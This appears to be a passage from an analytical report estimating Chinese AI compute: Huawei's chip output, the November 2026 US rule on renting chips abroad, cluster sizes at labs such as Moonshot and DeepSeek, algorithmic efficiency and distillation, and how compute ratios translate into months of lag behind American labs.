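If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Epoch projects that its output would reach about 1 million H100e a year by 2028. Nvidia's would be close to 100 million. Huawei's disadvantage has two parts, the amount of usable memory and the amount of compute that each chip gets from it:

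| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in compute per GB | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined lead | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The table leaves out Huawei's foreign and non-HBM memory, which is why it shows a much larger 2026 lead for Nvidia than the 26 times implied by total output. By 2028, more Chinese memory will have removed much of the first disadvantage, but Nvidia's newer chips will have enlarged the second. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be only 11% of Nvidia's.

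The 2028 projection could be somewhat low because Epoch assumes that Huawei's chip that year will be the Ascend 960. If Huawei made only the faster 970 that year, the same amount of memory would support about 1.8 million H100e. But CXMT has to make that memory. Korean companies began shipping the HBM3 generation in 2022, and Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 output is usable.

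McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) tested a deliberately generous scenario of 2 million Ascends in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. If the 2027 chips are counted as 950s, they equal about 2 million H100e, which McGuire puts at 2% of Nvidia's output. The scenario ignores the memory shortage, so it is better read as an upper limit than a forecast.

Many of the more optimistic-sounding figures from banks and market researchers are shares of the Chinese market, which can rise simply because imports fall. UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* gives Morgan Stanley's estimate of 70% by the end of the decade. UBS's 90% is compatible with Epoch's low projection if China can get few foreign chips.

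The market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur expect China's total AI computing capacity to reach 2,577 exaFLOP/s in 2026 and 10,524 by 2030, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. If these are 16-bit figures like the government's, China would add an average of 2 million H100e a year from 2027 to 2030. That is twice what Epoch expects Huawei to make with Chinese memory in 2028, although other Chinese chipmakers would also contribute. The official figure for September 2026 is already higher than the forecast for the year.

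In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, China's memory makers start 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, and Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e that year. That would be more in one year than IDC expects the whole country to have, but at most 18% of Epoch's estimate for Nvidia in 2028.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had long let Chinese companies rent advanced chips from foreign owners without the licence they needed to buy them. BIS (2026) repeated in May that they needed this licence even if the chips were for a data centre outside China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS hadn't considered computing power an export, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user.

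Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, 760 chips could perform 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, about a twelfth of a K3-scale run.

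The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an owner can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between sites. It also covers access through intermediaries and, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), training models for Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. Owners who already rent to Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

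To make smuggling harder, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if they report their shipments each month.

The rented chips make up a fifth of all Chinese compute, but ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The rule could have an even larger effect on future growth. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected rented capacity to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. That increase was over 40% of all the compute it expected China to add.

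How much rented compute the rule will block depends on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10% blocked puts the growth of China's training capacity a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require blocking roughly half.

Enforcement should be easier because three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. But the rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, and the company that runs two of the Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, whose apps depend on such systems. The rule also appears not to cover data centres inside the US. Its legal basis is open to challenge too, since BIS had previously asked Congress for power over remote access.

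The early signs are that the rule is having some effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of spare rental capacity in Asia.

### Why the approved H200s haven't arrived

Legal imports could in principle add more compute than China's own factories. In December 2025 the US government announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and in January BIS began considering licences case by case. McGuire calculated that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce in any single year until at least 2028. Those chips would also have doubled Zakaria's total.

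Under the licences, an independent laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the US, according to BIS, and the Chinese buyer has to screen remote users. The total processing performance of the exported chips also can't exceed half that of the chips shipped to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. These conditions slow sales but would still allow very large ones.

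The main obstacle has been the Chinese government, which told companies to find alternatives to Nvidia's products and has in effect blocked H200 imports to create demand for Chinese chips. In July 2026, US officials called the number of Nvidia processors shipped since the approval "trivial", The Business Times reports. A large number of H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, so China could add to its supply quickly by letting them in.

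McGuire argued that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. That explanation is less convincing now that China has turned down a much better chip for most of a year. China is more likely trying to protect Huawei and other domestic suppliers, even though this leaves Chinese labs with less compute in the short term.

Chinese companies have instead tried to use H200s outside China, where Beijing's import policy doesn't apply. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to put 1.12 million of them in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. According to ChinaTalk, BIS returned all the applications without acting on them.

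## How much one lab can put into one training run

A training run on all 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's national count would perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, assuming the middle values for 8-bit training on Nvidia chips. That is almost 300 times the estimate for Kimi K3. No Chinese lab could attempt it, because the chips are spread across many companies and data centres, and the companies need most of them to serve users and run experiments.

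### From the national total to one cluster

An outsider can estimate the largest run with a chain of fractions:

chips in the run = national total × lab's share × share for research and training × share of those that the final run occupies × share in one connected cluster.

The fourth factor is easy to get wrong. Published estimates usually give the final run's share of the compute in a whole development programme, which is lower than its share of the chips while it is running. If the final run uses a fifth of a year-long programme's compute and lasts 90 days, then during those days it occupies

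0.2 × 365 / 90 ≈ 81%

of the research chips.

Suppose a well-supplied lab has 5% of the national total. It uses half of its chips for research and training, as OpenAI did in 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Half of the chips available for the final run are of one type and in one connected cluster. Then

2.8 million × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.81 × 0.5 ≈ 28,000 H100e,

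or 1% of the national total. Nvidia chips could deliver about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, three times K3's estimate. Ascend 910Cs with the same H100e would deliver about half as much, because they can't train at 8 bits.

A lab with only 1% of the national total, but all its chips in one cluster, would have 11,000 H100e for the run, enough for 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than K3. The larger lab has five times as many chips but can do a run only two and a half times as large.

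These fractions are assumptions, but Meta's are similar or lower. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Meta owned more than 700,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The largest run it disclosed the following year used 32,000. That is less than 5% of Meta's chips, and 13% of the 248,000 H100e that Epoch attributes to Meta's AI lab. The hypothetical Chinese lab puts 20% of its chips into one run, which may be too high.

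### What Chinese labs reportedly have

Chinese labs seldom publish chip counts, so most of the known figures come from leaks and unnamed sources. The figure of 16,000 Huawei accelerators for DeepSeek comes from the leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's paid services process 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and that these chips could process 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran V4-Flash. Serving users would then take between a fifth and nine tenths of the chips. DeepSeek's Nvidia chips probably matter more for pretraining. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*, citing the Financial Times, reports that DeepSeek bought a large inventory before the US bans and trains in China, but gives no number.

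Moonshot has disclosed very little about its training hardware. One of its executives said in November 2025 that it had trained K2 Thinking on H800s, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Moonshot claims to build models with fewer high-end AI chips* (2025). For K3 there are only reports and accusations. Three people told The Information that Moonshot used Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Their account matches part of an accusation by the White House official Michael Kratsios.

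Bloomberg reported that Moonshot also has about 20,000 of Nvidia's older Hopper chips from Alibaba's cloud. The Next Web says these chips trained K3, while Reuters, citing the same report, says only that Moonshot has access to them. Bloomberg's sources said they were H200s. Alibaba called that "completely groundless" but didn't deny the arrangement. The type matters because the H20, which is also a Hopper chip, is much slower.

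*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays another Bloomberg report, which describes a contract for 32 B300 servers in Qingyang. Moonshot disputes the documents. The rental cost about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg puts at roughly 350% above the American rate. On those terms, the 4,200 B300s needed for a 90-day K3-scale run would cost about $1.1 billion.

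ByteDance has the largest reported cluster. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* reports that it has access to about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a cloud company. The only figure for its stockpile is less reliable. *Chinese Tech Giants Bypass US Chip Restrictions Through Offshore AI Training Networks* cites an analysis that put ByteDance's 2024 orders at about 230,000 Hopper chips, including H20s. Depending on the mix, that could be 34,000 to 230,000 H100e.

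| Lab | Chips | Status of the claim | H100e | Days for a K3-scale run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 16,000 Huawei chips, if 950DTs | Leaked | 8,200 | 150 |
| Moonshot | 20,000 Hoppers, if H200s | Reported, Alibaba denies the type | 20,000 | 41 |
| Moonshot | 20,000 Hoppers, if H20s | Hypothetical | 3,000 | 270 |
| Moonshot | 256 B300s (eight per server) | Reported, Moonshot disputes it | 590 | 1,500 |
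| ByteDance | 36,000 B200s | Reported | 90,000 | 10 |

The last column assumes that every chip works on the run. It uses 1.13 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the 950DT, DeepSeek's H800 speed for the H200, a proportionally lower speed for the H20, and 16% of the 8-bit peak for Blackwell chips. The Qingyang servers would add almost nothing to a large run, though they matter as evidence about export controls.

Tencent and Alibaba have said more publicly, though without giving totals. Tencent's president Martin Lau said in May 2025 that the company had enough high-end chips to train "a few more generations" of models (Tom's Hardware, *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*). Tencent has since looked for more chips abroad. ServerNews' *Tencent* mentions tens of thousands of Nvidia chips through the Japanese company Datasection, and 100,000 from Oracle in a deal Oracle dropped in November 2026.

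Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (2026) reports that Alibaba's T-Head unit had shipped more than 560,000 chips by May, but they went to over 400 outside customers, so the total doesn't show how many Alibaba can train on. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* reports that Alibaba said in November it was training its next Qwen model on in-house chips. Alibaba didn't say how many it was using, or whether it was using them for all of pretraining.

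### Experiments, final runs and users

American labs have far more compute than Chinese labs. Epoch estimates how much each of the five largest had in December 2025 for research, training and serving users.

| Lab | H100e | 90% range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
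| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo on Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX's chip counts |

OpenAI alone had slightly more than the 1.6 million H100e in China's official count for the same month. If OpenAI put 20% of its chips into one run, like the hypothetical Chinese lab, it could reach about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, somewhat below the speculative figure for the largest 2026 models.

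The estimate for Google DeepMind also uses a chain of fractions. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which Epoch assumes 69% were installed and running. Half of those served Google's cloud business. DeepMind's models used perhaps 35% of that half, and DeepMind used perhaps 57% of the other half, for a total of 46% of the working chips. The range is so wide because the 35% and 57% are largely guesswork.

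OpenAI's even split of compute between research and serving users is fairly recent. In 2024 a larger share went to research, and most of that went to experiments rather than final runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), also use much more compute for experiments than for final runs, although Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. A lab has to test whether a new method still works at larger scales before it commits months of chip time to that method.

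Cunningham's estimate that the final run uses a fifth or less of a programme's compute is therefore reasonable for a Chinese lab. He thinks a K3-scale programme, run mostly on domestic hardware, would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. Over nine months, that comes to 13.5 to 27 million chip-days. The final run needs 2.45 million chip-days, or 9% to 18% of the total.

Those chips would cost $2.8 to $5.5 billion at September prices, including servers and buildings. They would be 16–31% of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. A lab that used as much compute to serve users as it did for development would need twice as many chips.

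The same calculation gives a plausible timetable for Moonshot. At the speed DeepSeek reached on H800s, a K3-scale programme takes about 4.1 million H200-days, or just under seven months on 20,000 chips. That is close to the roughly six months between Moonshot's major model releases, though the match may be partly luck, since Moonshot has other chips and also has to serve users.

### Joining separate sites or different chips

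If a lab could join all its sites, the last fraction in the chain would rise to one. Chips that share a copy of the model exchange data too often for a long-distance link, so each site would hold complete copies and send only gradients to the others.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its gradients take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. Suppose it trains on 35 trillion tokens in 90 days, in batches of 100 million tokens. A batch then takes 22 seconds, and exchanging the gradients between two sites in that time requires

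5.6 TB / 22 s ≈ 250 GB/s

in each direction. A single Blackwell chip can send more than three times as much within its rack, but between cities this takes a dedicated fibre connection of about 2 terabits per second. Distance itself matters little, because a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about 5 milliseconds. The sites could also exchange updates only once every 100 batches, which would cut the average traffic to 20 gigabits per second. But the copies would drift apart between exchanges, and the model might learn less from the same text.

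Moonshot may have joined data centres in this way for K3. According to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, which relays The Information, no single supplier had enough Blackwells, so Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud companies and its engineers tuned the network between the data centres. The report is evidence that sites can be joined, but not that joining them is efficient, because the distance between the sites and the efficiency of the joint run aren't public.

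Combining different makes of chip is harder. Suppose a lab adds 10,000 Ascend 910Cs to 10,000 H800s. At the speeds used earlier, an H800 delivers 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a 910C about 1.2 × 10¹⁴. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the H800s wait for the Ascends, and the combined cluster is about a third slower than the H800s alone. If the work is divided in proportion to speed, the cluster is about a third faster than the H800s alone, before any losses from joining the two systems.

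Those losses could easily cancel the gain. Cunningham points out that Chinese chips differ in software, communication systems and number formats. Platforms such as SenseTime's SenseCore can send separate jobs to chips from different vendors, but he found little public evidence of anyone training a single model on a mix of them. For now, it is safer to count only the largest group of matching chips towards a run and assign the rest, such as the estimated 142,000 accelerators that Cambricon shipped in 2025, to experiments and serving.

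### When a model is too large to serve

A lab can have enough FLOP/s to pretrain a model that it can't serve well. In pretraining, chips work on millions of tokens at once and can do other work while data travels between them. In serving, the model generates an answer one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer. If the model's experts are spread over servers with slow links, each layer adds a delay, so the model runs best when it fits inside one scale-up domain.

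A system has room for a trillion parameters per terabyte of memory if half of its memory holds parameters at 4 bits each and the rest holds users' conversations and other data.

| System | Memory (TB) | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia H20s | 0.8 | 0.8 trillion |
| 8 Nvidia H200s | 1.1 | 1.1 trillion |
| 8 Nvidia B300s | 2.3 | 2.3 trillion |
| 128 Alibaba Zhenwu M890s | 18 | 18 trillion |
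| 72 Nvidia GB300s | 21 | 21 trillion |
| 384 Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 49 | 49 trillion (25 trillion at 8 bits) |

By this rule K3 doesn't fit on any of the eight-chip servers, although 20,000 H200s could pretrain it in six weeks. The limit isn't absolute, since Moonshot serves K3 largely on H20s and recommends that customers connect at least 64 chips. But the service ran short of capacity, and Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within 48 hours of launch. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* described similar trouble in 2025, when users complained that Kimi K2 was slow.

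Serving limits also affect what a lab chooses to train. Modern reinforcement learning, a large part of post-training, spends most of its time generating answers, so it takes longer on a model that is slow to serve. For a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP, the best model at a sparsity of 30 has about 7.8 trillion total parameters, and the best at a sparsity of 8 has about 3 trillion. A lab without large systems would have to lean towards the less sparse design, which uses compute less efficiently.

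Huawei's and Alibaba's systems have enough memory for the larger design, but they are scarce. Asianet reports waits of up to six months for large Chinese servers. Before K3, the largest Chinese models had 1.6 trillion parameters (Chen, 2026, *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*). Alibaba plans to train Qwen models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters on a chip due in early 2027, which will come in systems of more than 1,000 chips.

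### Which labs the November 2026 rule hits hardest

The new US limits on renting chips abroad probably hurt Moonshot most, because it rents its training capacity and prefers foreign providers. A source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said losing all overseas access would lengthen the time between major releases from six months to a year or more, and that capacity in China couldn't make up the difference. If development time depends mainly on compute, this implies at least half of Moonshot's training capacity is abroad. The source expected Kimi K4 around mid-2027. Moonshot has since looked for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

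ByteDance may lose more chips, but it has other sources of supply. Hindustan Times reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are believed to hold large Nvidia stockpiles and are first in line for the best domestic chips. They can also cover the cost of delays with income from other businesses, while the smaller labs are unprofitable and need new models to raise money.

The rule will still affect the large companies. An analyst quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) names Alibaba and Moonshot as the labs most dependent on foreign data centres, which makes Alibaba's move to in-house chips more urgent. Tencent expects its next model to take longer, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*, but it serves its cloud customers mainly on domestic chips.

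Hindustan Times counts DeepSeek among the labs with a much worse outlook. That seems too pessimistic about this rule's effect, since DeepSeek reportedly trains in China and has already adapted its models to Ascend. Zhipu has also worked with Huawei, but the rule could still delay its next flagship, GLM-5.5, into 2027. This suggests that Zhipu's Ascend systems can't yet replace the capacity it rents.

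## Adjusting for better algorithms and distillation

The chip counts so far are for a Chinese lab that performs as many operations as the American lab it wants to match. That is the right assumption for a question about pretraining scale, but most people who ask whether China could train another Grok 4 care about what the model can do. A lab with better methods can get the same ability from fewer operations.

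### Effective compute

A run's effective compute is m × C, where C is its training compute and m is the algorithmic multiplier, measured against some reference method. For a target given in effective compute,

chips = target ÷ (m × delivered speed per chip × seconds of running).

At the speed Cunningham's estimate implies, a lab needs 113,000 Ascend 950DTs to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If its methods are three times as efficient as those behind the model it wants to match, it needs only 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes 38,000 chips over the same period.

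The comparison has to be with the American lab's methods. Being three times as efficient as the methods of 2024 is no advantage if the American lab is too. With both multipliers measured against the same reference,

C of the Chinese run = C of the American run × (American m ÷ Chinese m).

Any improvement that both labs use cancels out. A developer that announces a threefold gain is often comparing a new model with its own previous one, so the figure may include improvements the other lab also uses and can't go straight into the formula.

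### Measuring the multiplier

The most direct method is to train a series of models of increasing size with each method and plot loss against compute. The multiplier is the horizontal distance between the two curves, and it may change along them. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks as C^−α with the old method and C^−β with the new one. Then

m ∝ C^(β/α − 1).

If the exponents α and β are equal, the multiplier is the same at every scale. If β is 20% larger than α, the multiplier grows by a factor of 1.6 with each tenfold increase in compute, so a multiplier measured at 10²⁰ FLOP would be about ten times too low for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

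An ablation takes less compute: researchers remove one improvement from a complete training recipe and measure how much extra compute the model needs to make up for it. They usually do this with small models, so they can miss improvements that matter mainly at scale.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows how much estimates of algorithmic progress can differ. An earlier estimate was that algorithms improved by a factor of 22,000 from 2012 to 2023. Small ablations and figures from other papers explained less than a factor of 100. Comparing scaling curves as well raised the explained gain to a factor of about 6,900. Most of that came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers. The advantage of transformers grows with compute, so small models improved much more slowly than large ones.

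The benchmark scores of finished models are a third kind of evidence. Epoch AI combines an index of these scores with data on training compute, then uses a regression to divide the improvement between more compute and better software. This captures gains from data and post-training that a loss curve misses. But compute has grown year after year while software has improved, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the training compute of many leading models is a guess. Anyone using this method also has to exclude compute figures inferred from benchmark scores, because using them would be circular.

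### Threefold a year, or much more?

The usual figure for algorithmic progress is a factor of three a year. It comes from 2024 research on language models released from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss halved about every eight months. The figure leaves out post-training, and most of the models studied predate reasoning models.

The compute needed to match an existing model seems to fall much faster. One way to measure this is to take a benchmark score and track the least training compute any model had used to reach it by each date. In Epoch's compute estimates and Artificial Analysis's benchmark index for models from 2023 to 2025, this minimum fell by a median of 16-fold a year across score levels, and by a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. The rates for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The highest rate comes from a level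 where the earliest model in the data is xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, reached that level earlier and plausibly with less compute, but the data exclude it because there is no good estimate of its compute.

These rates probably overstate how fast algorithms improved. Later models may have been trained more closely for the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to answering. The rates also include the benefit of learning from stronger models. Still, threefold could be right only if a follower's compute had been badly mismeasured.

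DeepSeek V4-Pro provides a check, but the result depends heavily on which model it is compared with. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's own paper describes V4 as comparable to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released after Grok 4 and GPT-5. V4-Pro's pretraining took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4 but about a seventh of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so a Chinese lab that beats it with a fraction of the compute may not have done anything other American labs can't do.

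### The gain from sparsity

MoE models are the clearest example of a gain that mostly cancels. Researchers at Apple trained models with different shares of active parameters, using equal compute. Their results suggest that a model with a sparsity of 8 matches a dense model trained with about three times the compute, and that one with a sparsity of 30 matches a dense model trained with about six times. Kimi K3 has a sparsity of 27, so its 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP might be equivalent to nearly 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of dense training.

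The experiments used budgets of roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of K3's, so applying the sixfold gain to K3 is a long extrapolation. The gain is also relative to a dense model such as Llama 3. If an American lab already trains at a sparsity of 8, a Chinese lab that goes to 30 gains a factor of two over it.

Even that gain may not reduce the number of chips proportionally, because greater sparsity also tends to lower MFU. If the lab needed half as much compute but MFU fell from 30% to 20%, it would save a quarter of its chips instead of half.

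### Can a Chinese lab be more efficient than an American one?

A new method narrows the gap between labs only if it gives a larger benefit to the lab with less compute. Epoch AI applied this test to three ways a lab might make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage: inventing better methods, copying them, and learning from a rival's models.

Scarcity pushes labs to invent. DeepSeek developed a form of attention that needs less memory and a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses fewer resources. A failed architecture experiment also wastes less compute when the run is small. But researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and many of the most important advances, including modern transformer language models and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after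 adjusting for prices. Epoch guesses that labs with more compute innovate faster. The fact that the gains from transformers depend on scale supports this guess, because the same invention can be worth more to a lab that uses it at a larger scale.

VOA reports that Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to changes in architecture and denies that distillation was responsible. Even if that's right, competitors can study the design because Moonshot has released K3's weights.

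Labs can copy new methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, several labs released their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as much. But American labs copy too, and a lab that understands a new method on the day of its release may still need three months to train a model with it. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a three-month delay amounts to a factor of 1.3.

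Copying is much more useful against an old target. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, 17 months before December 2026. If methods have improved threefold a year and the Chinese lab has access to all the improvements, its multiplier is

3^(17/12) ≈ 4.7.

Matching Grok 4 would then take 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 120,000 Ascend 950DTs for 90 days instead of 570,000. The same reduction doesn't apply to matching a model that an American lab is training now, because that lab has had the same 17 months to improve its algorithms.

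### Distillation

Distillation is the only route that clearly favours the follower, because the leading lab has no stronger model to imitate. A lab distils by collecting a stronger model's answers, and if possible its reasoning, and training its own model to imitate them.

The savings are largest in post-training. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model finds good solutions by trial and error, while a distilled model starts from solutions another model has already found. CNAS (2026) adds that American data centres generate the training examples, which leaves the Chinese developer's own chips free for other work. The computation used to generate those examples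 is not included in C for the Chinese run.

DeepSeek's experiments with R1 show both the power of the method and its limits. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with these results on tests of mathematics (AIME and MATH) and science (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
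| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI puts the training data at around 4 billion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model,

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

which is about 0.02% of the compute behind R1. But Alibaba had already pretrained the Qwen model on 18 trillion tokens, and that took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as R1's whole training. The distillation itself cost almost nothing because someone had already paid for a good base model.

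How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch finds that it reduces the compute needed severalfold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Broader evidence is limited. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but other improvements also contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models often do noticeably worse on tests of factual knowledge. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can narrow a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

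Chinese labs appear to have plenty of data for distillation. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as the R1 experiments used. In a September report, Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in presenting distillation as a large part of China's progress, but outside researchers also think it matters. Hindustan Times reports that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates the Chinese lag could almost double without distillation.

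The supply of data for distillation may now shrink. Anthropic says its new defences have reduced data harvesting by 90–99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attempts to recover a model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. However, Chinese labs can also learn from visible output. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that when a model writes code, the customer can still see its commands and edits, and a Chinese lab can run tests to see which of them worked. Once one Chinese lab has absorbed a skill, others can also distil it from that lab's model.

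Some Chinese developers have their own reasons to stop distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder Zhang Yiming banned the company's AI division from doing so, and Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly lead to overtaking it.

Distillation may let a lab reach a given ability with a smaller model, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips needed to pretrain a model of a given size. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution drew a similar distinction, telling VOA that blocking distillation mainly slows post-training and intermediate releases, while losing rented chips hurts the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

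### From a compute ratio to months

Policy debates usually express the gap between American and Chinese AI in months. The most cited conversion from compute to months comes from the Institute for Progress. As ChinaTalk describes it, the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute, that should put the American labs about 13 months ahead, but distillation lets the Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

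The conversion contains a growth rate. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a follower with 1/R as much is where the leader was

t = 12 × ln R / ln g

months ago. Putting in R = 16 and t = 13 gives

g = 16^(12/13) ≈ 13.

The institute's estimate therefore implies that effective compute at the American frontier grows about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a lag of 6.5 months corresponds to a ratio of 4 in effective compute, so distillation must have reduced the ratio from 16 to 4. This is why 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

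The estimate that effective compute grows 13-fold a year agrees with the standard figures. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, and threefold algorithmic progress brings that to 15-fold, which gives a lead of 12.3 months. But progress hasn't been steady. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before. If 13-fold were the average over those four years and the index followed effective compute, growth would have been about 6-fold a year in the first two years and 29-fold a year in the last two.

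| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead at a ratio of 4 | Lead at a ratio of 16 | Lead at a ratio of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold (slower half) | 9 months | 19 months | 27 months |
| 13-fold (implied by the institute) | 6.5 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| 15-fold (fivefold compute, threefold algorithms) | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 29-fold (faster half) | 5 months | 10 months | 14 months |

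The last column uses the ratio of the speculative figure for the largest American runs of 2026 to the estimate for Kimi K3. The estimated lead can differ by half a year depending on whether the ratio compares total compute stocks or single runs.

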